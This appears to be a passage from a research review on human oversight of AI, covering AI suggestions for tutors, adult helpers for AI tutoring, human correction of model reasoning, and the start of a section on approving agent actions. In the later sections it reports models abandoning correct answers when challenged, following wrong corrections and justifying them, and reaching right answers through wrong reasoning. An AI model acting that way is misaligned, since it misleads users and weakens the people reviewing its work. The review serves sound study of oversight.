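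AI suggestions that tutors call up have a similar weakness, because tutors have to realise they need help. The tutor who answered "That was a good effort" to 15 − 6 = 11 may have thought the reply was fine and so seen no reason to ask for a suggestion. Lower-rated tutors were no more likely than others to use the tool in a given session. Errors get through draft review when tutors miss a problem in the AI's message, and noticing a problem in their own message may be harder.

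The software could remedy this by offering a suggestion whenever a student makes a mistake, even if the tutor hasn't asked for one. This would reach tutors who don't know they need help, but it would also interrupt those who don't need it and move the design closer to draft review.

*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that emerging research suggests the human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. The Tutor CoPilot trial can't support that claim, because a human tutor led every session and no students used the AI alone.

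### The $20 figure

Wang and colleagues estimate that Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a typical coaching programme. The $20 covers only GPT-4 usage fees, which came to $1,419.66 over two months for 429 tutors. It leaves out the cost of building the tool and training tutors to use it.

The $20 figure also reflects light use. Tutors held only about five sessions each with the study's students and pressed the button in fewer than a third of them. If the bill covered only those sessions, the fees for a full-time tutor who used the tool all day would be much higher than $20, though probably still small compared with a salary.

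The tutor's salary is the more important cost, because Tutor CoPilot doesn't reduce it. FutureEd's *From the Field* says Tutor CoPilot aims to strengthen human teaching, while LearnLM moves to replace it. If a school can't afford enough tutors, a suggestion tool won't give it more, though it may help the ones it has teach a little better.

### Replications and similar tools

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public replication of the trial and no journal version of the paper. The researchers seem to have sought journal publication, since in November 2024 they filled in Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary*, a form for submissions to the Nature family of journals. One of the lead researchers worked part-time with FEV Tutor to build the tool into its platform, which is another reason to want an independent test.

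A World Bank team in Nigeria tested a programme in which students used a chatbot themselves while teachers guided them. An article by the training company AI CERTs says the team replicated the benefits, with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in six weeks, but this design differs from one in which tutors lead the session and call up AI suggestions.

Lu and colleagues' trial of AI-suggested essay comments is a closer match, and it also found no clear gain on a later test. J-PAL says other tutoring companies, including Eedi, have adapted the idea for their own chat systems, but gives no results for those versions.

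### Do tutors keep the skill?

If tutors learn from the suggestions, a few months with the tool could make them better for years, and its value would be greater than the small gain on exit tickets. But tutors could instead stop working out their own explanations and come to depend on the tool, as students in the Turkish trial seem to have done with their chatbot.

The trial provides little evidence on whether tutors learn from the tool. In a final survey, tutors who had it were no more confident than the others at recognising students' mistakes, and didn't rate themselves as any better at fixing them. That is mildly discouraging, but people are often poor judges of their own teaching, and seven weeks of occasional use isn't long. Learning would also undermine the 14-point estimate, because a tutor who had learned from the tool would teach better even in sessions where they didn't press the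 button.

Wang and colleagues list tutors' skill retention as a question for future work, but they can no longer study it with the same tutors on the same platform. FEV Tutor added Tutor CoPilot to all its sessions after the trial, ending the comparison with tutors who lacked it, and the company had stopped operating by January 2025. Another provider could test retention by giving the tool to half its tutors for a term, switching it off, and then comparing their students' pass rates with those of the other tutors' students.

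## Adults who keep students working with an AI tutor

In some schools, an adult gets students to log on and keep working while an AI tutor does the teaching. Nobody checks what the AI writes, so any errors reach the students.

Support from these adults seems to increase practice, but in the most direct test it added only one to four minutes a week and didn't improve reading. Students practised far more where schools made the software the main activity of a compulsory session, so how schools organise the work may matter more than the helper.

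### What the helper does

To keep students engaged, adults usually start by setting a fixed time for using the program, because students rarely use it much on their own. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites evidence that the median US user of Khan Academy, an online library of lessons and exercises, practises for only a few hours a year.

A helper might start a session by checking in with a small group and agreeing on what each child will do. While the children work, the helper sorts out forgotten passwords and nudges anyone who has lost focus. The group might then spend a few minutes reflecting on how the session went. Check-ins and reflection take time away from practice, so they help only if students work harder in the remaining time or attend more often.

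A helper with a larger group also has to decide whom to visit. Thomas, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring*, note that the students who ask for help are often the more confident ones, so a helper who only responds to requests may miss those who are stuck. Some programs therefore give the helper a live dashboard of each student's progress and idle time. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier short study by Holstein and colleagues in which a similar system tripled students' learning gains and drew teachers towards those who had started with less knowledge. But an idle-time alert would miss a student who keeps guessing, or one whom the AI has just misled.

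### Two trials with young readers

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of this kind of support, with 355 students in grades 1 to 5 (roughly ages 6 to 11). All the students had access to the same AI reading program. The researchers randomly assigned some to use it alone and others to use it in groups of two to five, with a helper in the room who gave no reading instruction.

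In the District A trial, sessions took place after school and the helpers were staff of the after-school programme. In the District B trial, sessions took place during the school day and the helpers were older children rather than adults: middle-school students who did well in English.

Every student was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Students working alone would spend the whole session on the program, while those with a helper would spend 15 minutes on it, between a 10-minute check-in and a short reflection. The company behind the program says that students typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week, so students with a helper would reach that level in two sessions only if both went exactly to plan.

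| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a helper | 84 | 36 |
| Students without a helper | 90 | 145 |
| Never logged on, without a helper | 39% | 47% |
| Minutes a week, without a helper | 2.18 | 5.23 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read a week, without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect on reading score, in standard deviations | −0.05 | −0.13 |

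The extra minute in District A could easily be due to chance, but the increase in stories read was statistically significant in both districts. The effect on reading scores was not distinguishable from zero in either district.

The weekly minutes are averages over all students and all weeks, including those with no use. The paper's abstract describes them as averages for only the students who used the program, but its tables do not. In the weeks when students without a helper logged on, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. But they logged on in only about four weeks, on average, of a program that ran for 14 to 31 weeks depending on the site.

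Helpers didn't clearly change the share of students who ever logged on. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that the researchers don't know why so many students stayed away. Some students may have found the program dull, and some teachers may have given them other things to do. A helper can encourage a child who is sitting in front of the program, but can't do much if the school has used the time for something else.

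Differences between sites suggest that the school's arrangements mattered a lot. At one District B school, students without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week, compared with 3 at the other. That 15-minute difference is larger than the estimated effect of a helper at any site. The 12 students with a helper at the first school averaged 27 minutes, close to the recommended 30. At one of the after-school sites, students with a helper used the program less than those without. The groups were small, so some of this variation is probably chance.

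### Why the reading result says little about the AI tutor

Every student in the two trials had access to the AI program, so the trials can't show whether it teaches reading. They compare the AI plus a helper with the AI alone, a comparison missing from the Eedi and Tutor CoPilot trials. However, the helpers provided encouragement rather than correction.

The extra practice was also too brief to produce a measurable effect. Helpers added about 22 minutes of use in District A and 98 in District B over the whole programme. Oreopoulos and Low cite an estimate that an hour of Khan Academy mathematics practice raises scores by 0.0086 standard deviations in the classrooms that use it most efficiently. At that rate, 98 minutes would add roughly 0.014 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for reading in District B runs from about −0.41 to +0.15, so the trial could not realistically have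 detected such a gain.

Robinson told Chalkbeat that the researchers "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the AI tutor works. The result is better evidence about the helpers than about the tutor. Adding this kind of support would probably not rescue a program that students barely use.

Sending helpers to particular students might work better. Among students working alone, those who used the program tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. Robinson and colleagues suggest that human support may matter most for students who are least likely to log on by themselves. This seems plausible, but the trials were too small to test it well.

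### Khanmigo in a compulsory session

In a two-year trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, students practiced much more because the software was the content of lessons they already had to attend. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades in each of 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks questions and gives hints but doesn't give answers. Students used the software in daily remedial mathematics sessions, which schools scheduled for 25 to 40 minutes in groups of roughly four to eight.

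A classroom teacher or intervention specialist led each session, handled the logistics, and could follow students' progress on a dashboard and adjust the level of their exercises. The other grades also had staffed sessions, with small-group teaching, worksheets or other practice software. Attendance was 94% in both groups. The trial therefore compares two ways of using a staffed session and can't show what the staff added.

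Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. In the second year, those still in the remedial programme averaged 45 minutes a week.

| Period | Effect on mathematics scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One term, averaged over both years | 0.04 |
| One school year, averaged over both years | 0.06 |
| First school year | 0.02 |
| Second school year | 0.08 |
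| Second school year, for a student who took part throughout | 0.14 |

The effect for one term is equivalent to 1.3 national percentile ranks. Its statistical significance is borderline, with a p-value of 0.039 by the main method and 0.051 by a more cautious one. The second year looks better than the first, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The figure of 0.14 is an estimate of the effect of active participation. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping the most improved students would have biased the comparison. They then divided the overall effect (0.084) by the share of terms that students in the chosen grades spent in the sessions (about 61%), as was done for the 14-point Tutor CoPilot estimate. If students kept some of the benefit after leaving, 0.14 is too high.

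The AI tutor probably contributed little to these gains. Nearly all students (96%) tried the chat at some point in the second year, but most didn't use it regularly. The median student wrote to Khanmigo on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of exercises that included a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain per hour of practice was also within the range that earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI.

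The sessions got students to do exercises, but mostly didn't get them to discuss mathematics with the AI. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the number of messages didn't detectably change. Saying "ask it what went wrong" just after a student makes a mistake might achieve more than saying "keep going", but the trial didn't test this.

The programme cost only about $15 per student per year because the schools were already paying the staff. A school without such sessions would also have to pay for the staff.

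### Earlier studies with remote tutors

Thomas and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tried a similar division of labour before schools had LLM tutors. In the 2022–23 school year, they studied 585 students, mostly from low-income families, at three US middle schools. The students used mathematics software that adjusts exercises to their level but doesn't hold conversations. Human tutors joined by video call to encourage them and help with difficult problems.

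The study at the first school had the best design, because one group kept using the software without extra help all year. The other group got a mathematics teacher in early spring, and remote tutors as well in late spring. The table gives the average minutes of use per week.

| | Autumn | Early spring | Late spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 18.6 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Extra help from early spring | 23.5 | 37.2 | 30.7 |

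Students' use of the AI tutor fell by 6 minutes when the human tutors arrived, but it fell by 10 minutes in the group without them, perhaps because students lose interest towards the end of the year. Thomas and colleagues therefore credit the human tutors with a modest gain in time. That is reasonable if use would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups, which nobody can check. The number of skills students mastered each week fell by about the same amount in both groups, so there was no clear gain in skills mastered.

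At the second school, tutors joined for only three weeks near the end of the year. Weekly use rose from 24 to 33 minutes. Students who were behind passed more lessons than before, while those at or above grade level passed fewer. The tutors visited every student in turn and may have interrupted some who were making good progress. This school had no comparison group.

The third school was the only one where tutors had a dashboard. All its students had tutors, so Thomas and colleagues could only compare an early phase with a later one. Students completed 0.36 more lessons per hour after the school went from one tutor for every eight students to one for every four. But sessions also became twice as long and half as frequent, so the extra tutors may not have caused the increase.

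None of the three studies assigned students at random or measured the effect on an outside test. Thomas and colleagues used past correlations between software use and test scores to suggest what the extra use might achieve. Those correlations could greatly overstate the benefit, because students who use software more may also be more motivated. The arrangement cost about $700 per student per year, compared with $3,500 to $4,300 for one intensive human tutoring programme.

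*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, included test scores. It studied 635 students at one middle school who used mathematics software alone in the autumn and with remote tutors in the spring. Tutors visited students with below-median scores without being asked, spending about 7.5 minutes with each per session. Students with higher scores had to ask for help, and one tutor covered about ten of them.

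Among students near the median, time on the software rose by 25% and the number of skills mastered by 36%. Their progress on a standardised test also sped up, by an amount equal to 61% of typical growth. But all the students got tutors in the spring, so something else about that term could explain the improvement. Progress was also very uneven, with average scores rising by 13 points in grade 5 and 3 points in grade 6, when 4 would be typical for either grade.

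For students at the median, the study found no clear difference between having human tutors visit them and having tutors wait for them to ask for help. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that the two approaches work equally well. If they do, a school could reserve its tutors' visits for students who are further behind.

The best test results from combining human tutors with software come from a design in which the person teaches. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long randomized trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which students alternated between days with an in-person tutor and days with software. These students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on state tests than students who had ordinary schooling. A separate trial of continuous human tutoring found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, but the alternating design cost about 30% less. The tutors did much more than keep students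 on task, so the result doesn't support a cheaper arrangement in which adults only encourage students.

### Is it the adult or the task?

Students may work with an AI tutor because they have a definite task that is hard to skip, whether or not an adult is encouraging them. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of what structure can do without extra adults. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County spent one class period on NUMI, practice software the researchers built.

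The software randomly gave each student either an AI tutor or ordinary worked solutions. It also randomly assigned students either to move on freely or to get three questions right in a row first, which the researchers call a mastery rule. Teachers followed a common script and had instructions to help with technical problems but not mathematics. Students in the same class could be in any of the four groups, so differences between teachers can't explain the results.

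Without the AI, the mastery rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row. A week later, they did no better on a test than students who had been free to move on. Structure alone can evidently increase practice a lot without increasing learning, so minutes of use may be a poor measure of how much human helpers improve learning.

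The AI tutor made more difference after a mistake, when it led students through the solution step by step without waiting to be asked. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, although they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. On the test a week later, 40.2% of students with both the rule and the AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those with only the rule, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

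FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage didn't extend to harder problems. That may be because the AI slowed students down and left them less time for the second, harder exercise. This result doesn't show that the AI is useless for difficult material.

Two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland also suggest that structure helps. The first, described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems and decided who should do them. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. In the second study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 university professors to add an AI assistant to their courses.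 Their students were less engaged and got lower grades than students in the same courses without the assistant.

The studies differed in their students, subjects and tools, and only the university study was randomized, so they can't establish that AI helps when teachers set the work and does harm when students use it as they like. The students who solved more Goblins problems may have been keener on mathematics. Use was still light, with only 6% of students spending half an hour a week on it. And when a teacher chooses a problem for a particular student, the structure comes from an adult, so structure and adult involvement aren't fully separate explanations.

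The first school in Thomas and colleagues' study offers some evidence that it also matters which adult supervises. In the autumn, a teacher of another subject supervised the software sessions. When a mathematics teacher took over for one group, weekly use rose by 14 minutes, while it fell by 2 minutes in the group that kept the original arrangement. Both arrangements had the same software and an adult in the room, so an adult's presence alone can't explain the difference. The mathematics teacher may have explained things better, expected more or set clearer tasks. But school administrators chose the groups, so the students may also have differed.

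Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some classes a helper and, in classes with and without one, randomly requiring some students to finish a set task before moving on. They would then need to test what students could do later without help. If helpers made a difference only for students without a set task, schools could get most of the benefit by changing the software. If helpers also made a difference for students with a set task, the case for paying them would be much stronger.

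## Correcting a model's reasoning step by step

LLMs usually do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. A person can change one of these steps and let the model finish from there, so in principle they can fix a mistake without solving the whole problem. This is a more direct intervention than keeping a student working with an AI tutor, where the adult doesn't change what the AI writes.

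Correcting a model's reasoning step by step works for only some errors. In a 2023 test, changing one step couldn't fix most of the wrong solutions, and a majority vote among several attempts gave some of the same benefit without human help. Later experiments suggest that people often miss the bad step, and that models sometimes ignore a good correction or follow a bad one.

### Sending uncertain questions to a person

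*Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) presents the Manual Correction System, which is designed to save human effort. People see only the questions the model seems unsure about, and they edit only one step of its reasoning.

The model first solves each question five times, with some randomness so that the solutions can differ. The system then measures how much the answers disagree. If *p*ₐ is the share of solutions that give the answer *a*, the *diversity entropy* is

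DE = −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ

where the sum runs over the different answers. The score is zero if all five solutions agree and highest if all five differ. The 40% of questions with the highest scores go to a person, who reads the most probable solution and can change, add or delete a step. The model then gets the question again, along with the corrected steps, and produces a final answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a park has 83 trees, of which 36 are willows and the rest are oaks, and the question is how many more oaks there are than willows. The model correctly worked out that there are 83 − 36 = 47 oaks, but then gave 47 as the answer. Suppose its five attempts gave 47 three times, 11 once and 36 once. With natural logarithms, the diversity entropy is

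−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

compared with a maximum of 1.61 for five answers. If that puts the question in the top 40%, a person sees it and adds the missing step, 47 − 36 = 11. The model then answers 11. A majority vote would have chosen 47.

On some kinds of question, disagreement among the model's five answers is a good warning that it may be wrong. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, the model was right 93% of the time when all five answers agreed and 48% of the time when they didn't. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, the five answers agreed on two-thirds of the questions. A third of those unanimous answers were wrong, and these wrong answers made up more than half of the model's errors.

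### What the edits added

Cai and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3 on twelve datasets: eight of arithmetic problems, two of common-sense questions and two of symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. They compared it with a single attempt and with a majority vote among the same five solutions. They also combined the vote with human edits. The table shows seven of the datasets.

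| Dataset | One attempt | Vote of five | Edits | Edits and vote | Errors one edit couldn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.8% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 97.2% | 8% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 85.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 64% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 70% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 84% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% | 92% |
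| Last letters | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 12% |
| Coin flips | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% | 100% |

On the arithmetic datasets, human edits raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points over a single attempt. Comparing the vote with and without edits is a fairer test of what the person added, and that difference was about 3 points on a typical dataset. Voting alone beat edits alone on five of the twelve datasets.

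The paper claims that correcting individual steps fixes most wrong solutions, but its error counts contradict this for nine of the twelve datasets. On GSM8K, a single edit could fix only 90 of 568 wrong solutions. In most of the rest, the model had misread the question, chosen the wrong formula or put the whole solution together wrongly. Even a reviewer who noticed every error could therefore have fixed only 16% of the wrong solutions with single edits.

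Choosing which questions to review saved effort. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points when people checked every GSM8K solution, and by 5.1 points, about 70% of that gain, when they checked only 40% of them.

The accuracy figures are out of date, since current models get nearly all of these school problems right. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. If so, a person reviewing a strong model's work will find fewer arithmetic slips and more solutions that were wrong from the start. But the comparison covers only a few older models, and an error that a model can't fix itself may still be easy for a person to fix.

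### What a correction costs

Cai and colleagues also proposed a way to decide how much to spend on people and how much on the model, which they call CAMLOP (Cost-utility Analysis Model for Human-in-the-Loop systems). It borrows a standard formula from economics for a shopper choosing between two goods. Let *x*₁ be the amount of human labour and *x*₂ the number of model runs, with prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a total budget *m*. The value of a combination is

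*u* = *x*₁ᶜ *x*₂ᵈ, subject to *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ = *m*

where *c* and *d* are positive numbers estimated from past choices or ratings. The best combination is

*x*₁ = (*c*/(*c* + *d*)) × (*m*/*p*₁) and *x*₂ = (*d*/(*c* + *d*)) × (*m*/*p*₂)

The researchers estimated *c* as 1.94 and *d* as 2.05 from users' satisfaction ratings. The formula would therefore split a $1 budget into 49 cents for people and 51 cents for the model. The paper prices a problem solved by a person at 12.5 cents and a model run at 8 cents, so the budget would cover 3.9 problems solved by people and 6.4 model runs.

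This formula is a poor guide to whether a system needs a person, because it always splits the budget in the same proportions. If model runs became a hundred times cheaper, the formula would still allocate 51 cents to them, enough for about 640 runs. It also assigns zero value to any plan without a person or without a model, although users in the study were fairly satisfied with both kinds of plan.

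These figures from the paper compare the plans directly on SingleEq. Human time is calculated from the paper's estimate that a correction takes 30 seconds.

| Plan | Accuracy | Cost per question | Human time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 93.2% | 12.5 cents | 60 seconds |
| Model, one attempt | 85.0% | 8 cents | None |
| Model, vote of ten | 92.5% | 80 cents | None |
| Vote of five, with edits to 40% of questions | 94.1% | 50.5 cents | 12 seconds |

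The plan with edits was the most accurate, but it was less than 1 point better than a person working alone and cost four times as much. Its main advantage was cutting human time by 80%. The six model runs cost 48 cents per question, and the person cost 2.5 cents. If model runs were a hundred times cheaper, the plan would cost about 3 cents per question, a quarter of the cost of a person working alone.

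### Feedback over several turns

A person can also tell the model what went wrong and let it try again. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps on 586 reasoning, programming and simulated household tasks. The 20 models tested had up to five turns per task, in which they could write and run Python code and propose up to two solutions.

In the main experiment, the feedback came from GPT-4 acting as a *simulated user* in place of a human. GPT-4 was much better at the tasks than most of the models it was helping. Each extra turn with tools raised success by roughly 1 to 8 percentage points, and GPT-4's feedback added about 2 to 17 more. For GPT-3.5, feedback raised success from 36.2% to 51.4%. Even without this feedback, models were told when their first solution was wrong, so the gain came from explaining the problem rather than just rejecting the answer.

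Bad feedback from a chat version of Llama 2 lowered GPT-3.5's success by 14 points. Models that were good at the tasks didn't always give good advice. A slightly stronger version of GPT-3.5 lowered the original's success by 10.4 points, while a version of Code Llama that solved far fewer problems raised it by 3.2. GPT-4 did not improve with its own feedback.

In a small check with human participants, GPT-3.5 succeeded 32.7% of the time after one turn of feedback from a person and 33.6% after one turn of feedback from GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4 was a fair substitute for these people, who took an average of 96 seconds to write each piece of feedback. The result doesn't show that ordinary users would do as well, particularly with a model that is better at the task than they are.

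### How specific the feedback should be

A reviewer can just say that an answer is wrong, point to the mistake, explain it, or supply the correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared feedback at several levels of detail. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly in software and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each answer, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial condition. That model also wrote the feedback. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers.

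| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even full instructions added only 9 points for the stronger model, because it fixed most of the errors without help. The smaller model gained 32 points. A planted error in someone else's answer may be easier for a model to fix than its own mistake, so the stronger model might need more help in practice.

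The researchers also took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. With this feedback, Gemini addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time, compared with 70% without it. That comparison is less reliable because it measures whether the new answer did what the user asked, not whether it was right. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the model that scored these answers.

Pointing to the first bad step may be a good compromise. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that models were poor at locating their own mistakes but did better on all five reasoning tasks when given the location. A person can delete the first bad step and everything after it, then ask the model to continue. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that some failed solutions reach the right answer when restarted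 this way. But it counted a failure as recoverable if any one of several new attempts succeeded, and a user would still have to identify the correct one.

Explaining a model's errors seems especially valuable on hard problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each question. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems when a stronger model explained its errors, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. The stronger model had the correct answers and, for these problems, full solutions, so it had much more information than most users would.

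Editing a model's reasoning may work better than describing the mistake in chat. In *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the corrector rewrites the faulty passage. The software then highlights the change, removes most of what came after it and hides numbers that might lead the model to repeat its old working. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the model solved 54% at the first attempt. One round of correction raised this to 65% through chat and 75% through edits. After four rounds, the figures were 80% for chat and 87% for edits.

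In most of these tests, a program with the reference solutions made the corrections. The edits also went through extra processing that the chat messages didn't, so editing alone may not explain the whole advantage. In a smaller test, university students corrected the model's reasoning on 200 of the hardest problems it had failed. The model reached the right answer on only 10 within one round of correction, but on 172 within four. By the fourth round, however, a student may have supplied much of the solution.

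### Can people find the bad step?

Simulated correctors that already have the answers avoid the hardest part of the job. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested 80 people recruited online. Each person checked four of Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to GSM8K problems, two right and two wrong. When they judged a solution to be wrong, they wrote a correction at the step they thought was faulty, and the model continued from there.

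About half the participants saw an ordinary chain of thought. The others saw a version divided into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 37 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| Participants who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected, among those participants | 60% | 36% |

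Guessing would give 50% in the second row. More than half of the participants (43 of 80) never recognised a wrong solution, although each saw two and the problems were school arithmetic. People rated the structured version as easier to use and more useful, but the differences in performance between the two groups could be due to chance. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the clearer layout.

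In normal use, this model gets about 95% of GSM8K problems right. If people misjudged right and wrong solutions equally often, about 32% of the time, then in 100 solutions they would catch about 3 of the 5 wrong ones but also object to about 30 of the 95 right ones. Some of those objections would be harmless, because the model would rework the problem and get the same answer. But the objections would still create a lot of needless work, and each could spoil a correct solution. Experts would presumably do better, and people with more practice might too.

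Many users can't inspect a model's reasoning steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide them. Even visible steps can mislead, and Zhou and colleagues saw models reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. A reviewer who fixes such a step improves the explanation but could also make a correct answer wrong.

### Good corrections ignored and bad ones followed

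Even when someone finds the error, the model may not use the correction. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a version of Claude 3.7 that reasons at length before answering started at about 50% on the mathematics competition. Even the best models there finished 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by using all the good feedback. The researchers had another model classify the remaining failures of the two Claude versions, and it attributed most of them to ignoring clear and accurate feedback. The models' confidence in their first answers didn't explain this. Making them discard answers they had already tried helped, but didn't solve the problem.

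Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found that models made too little use of inserted reasoning when it was correct and were too easily misled by it when it was irrelevant. They gave ten open models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that the ten could rarely or never solve. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. They then took problems that all 15 models in the study could reliably solve and inserted reasoning about a different question, which lowered average success from 100% to 74.9%.

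AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 models at math, recovered from inserted text about the wrong question only 33% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. How well a model solves problems alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle someone else's steps. However, models wrote the inserted text, and most people would not make a mistake as strange as writing about the wrong question.

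A person's mistaken edit may be more dangerous because it looks relevant. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong correction and then justify the result. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that merely challenging models' answers lowered their accuracy. Newer models may be less easily swayed than the old ones in that experiment. But there seem to be few tests of real people editing the reasoning of the strongest 2026 models, so it is hard to say how often human edits now make correct answers worse.

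### Correction without a person

Human review is worthwhile only if it helps more than cheaper methods would. The simplest of these is to ask the model to check its own work, which early models did badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 solve 200 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of reviewing its own answers. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop it from changing solutions that were already right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Much of the value of "right or wrong" feedback may therefore come from telling the model when to keep its answer.

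Newer models are much better at correcting their own reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 consistently improved by revising their work, although later rounds helped less. Gemini 3 Flash also fixed 86% of planted errors without feedback. It is no longer generally true that models need outside information to correct their reasoning, but such information still helps.

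Majority voting is another strong alternative, and it doesn't require anyone to judge which step is wrong. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. With nine responses per question, voting got 88.2% right and debate got 83.0%. Some of the benefit that people attribute to criticism may come from making more attempts. A study of human correction should therefore compare it with a majority vote that costs about as much as the reviewer.

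Checking programs are better still when a task has a test that a computer can run. A program can substitute x = 4 into 3(x + 2) = 18 and confirm that both sides equal 18, and fatigue won't affect its accuracy. But it finds only the errors it tests for. In the example of the trees, 83 − 36 = 47 is correct arithmetic, so a calculator would show no error. The model stopped one step too early, and a program could detect that only if it could interpret the question.

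Judge models, which are LLMs that assess other models' answers, can in principle read the question, but they may share the solver's blind spots. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in a solution even when they could see a correct solution. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 205 of the planted errors only when it had feedback. The judge, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the corrected answer with one that still contained the error and preferred the corrected one only 55% of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time, though which answer was right was less certain in those cases.

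A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore conclude that human feedback is useless even though it is fixing errors that neither model detects. Human correction is most worth paying for on these errors. They are also hard to send to a person automatically, because a model that makes the same mistake on every attempt has a diversity entropy of zero.

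## Approving plans and stepping in while an agent acts

A wrong step in a model's reasoning does no damage until someone relies on the answer. An agent that uses software, browses the web or analyses data can also send emails, delete files and spend money while it works, so a person may need to step in before it finishes.

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to find the students struggling with brackets, write each one a worksheet and email it to their parents. The teacher could edit the agent's plan before it starts, approve each email before it goes out, stop the agent and take over, or answer its questions.

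People can help in all of these ways, but not very reliably. In experiments, people's edits fixed a few bad plans and made some good ones worse, and people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Taking over from the agent has produced the best results so far, but in a very small study where the researchers acted as the users.

### Editing the plan

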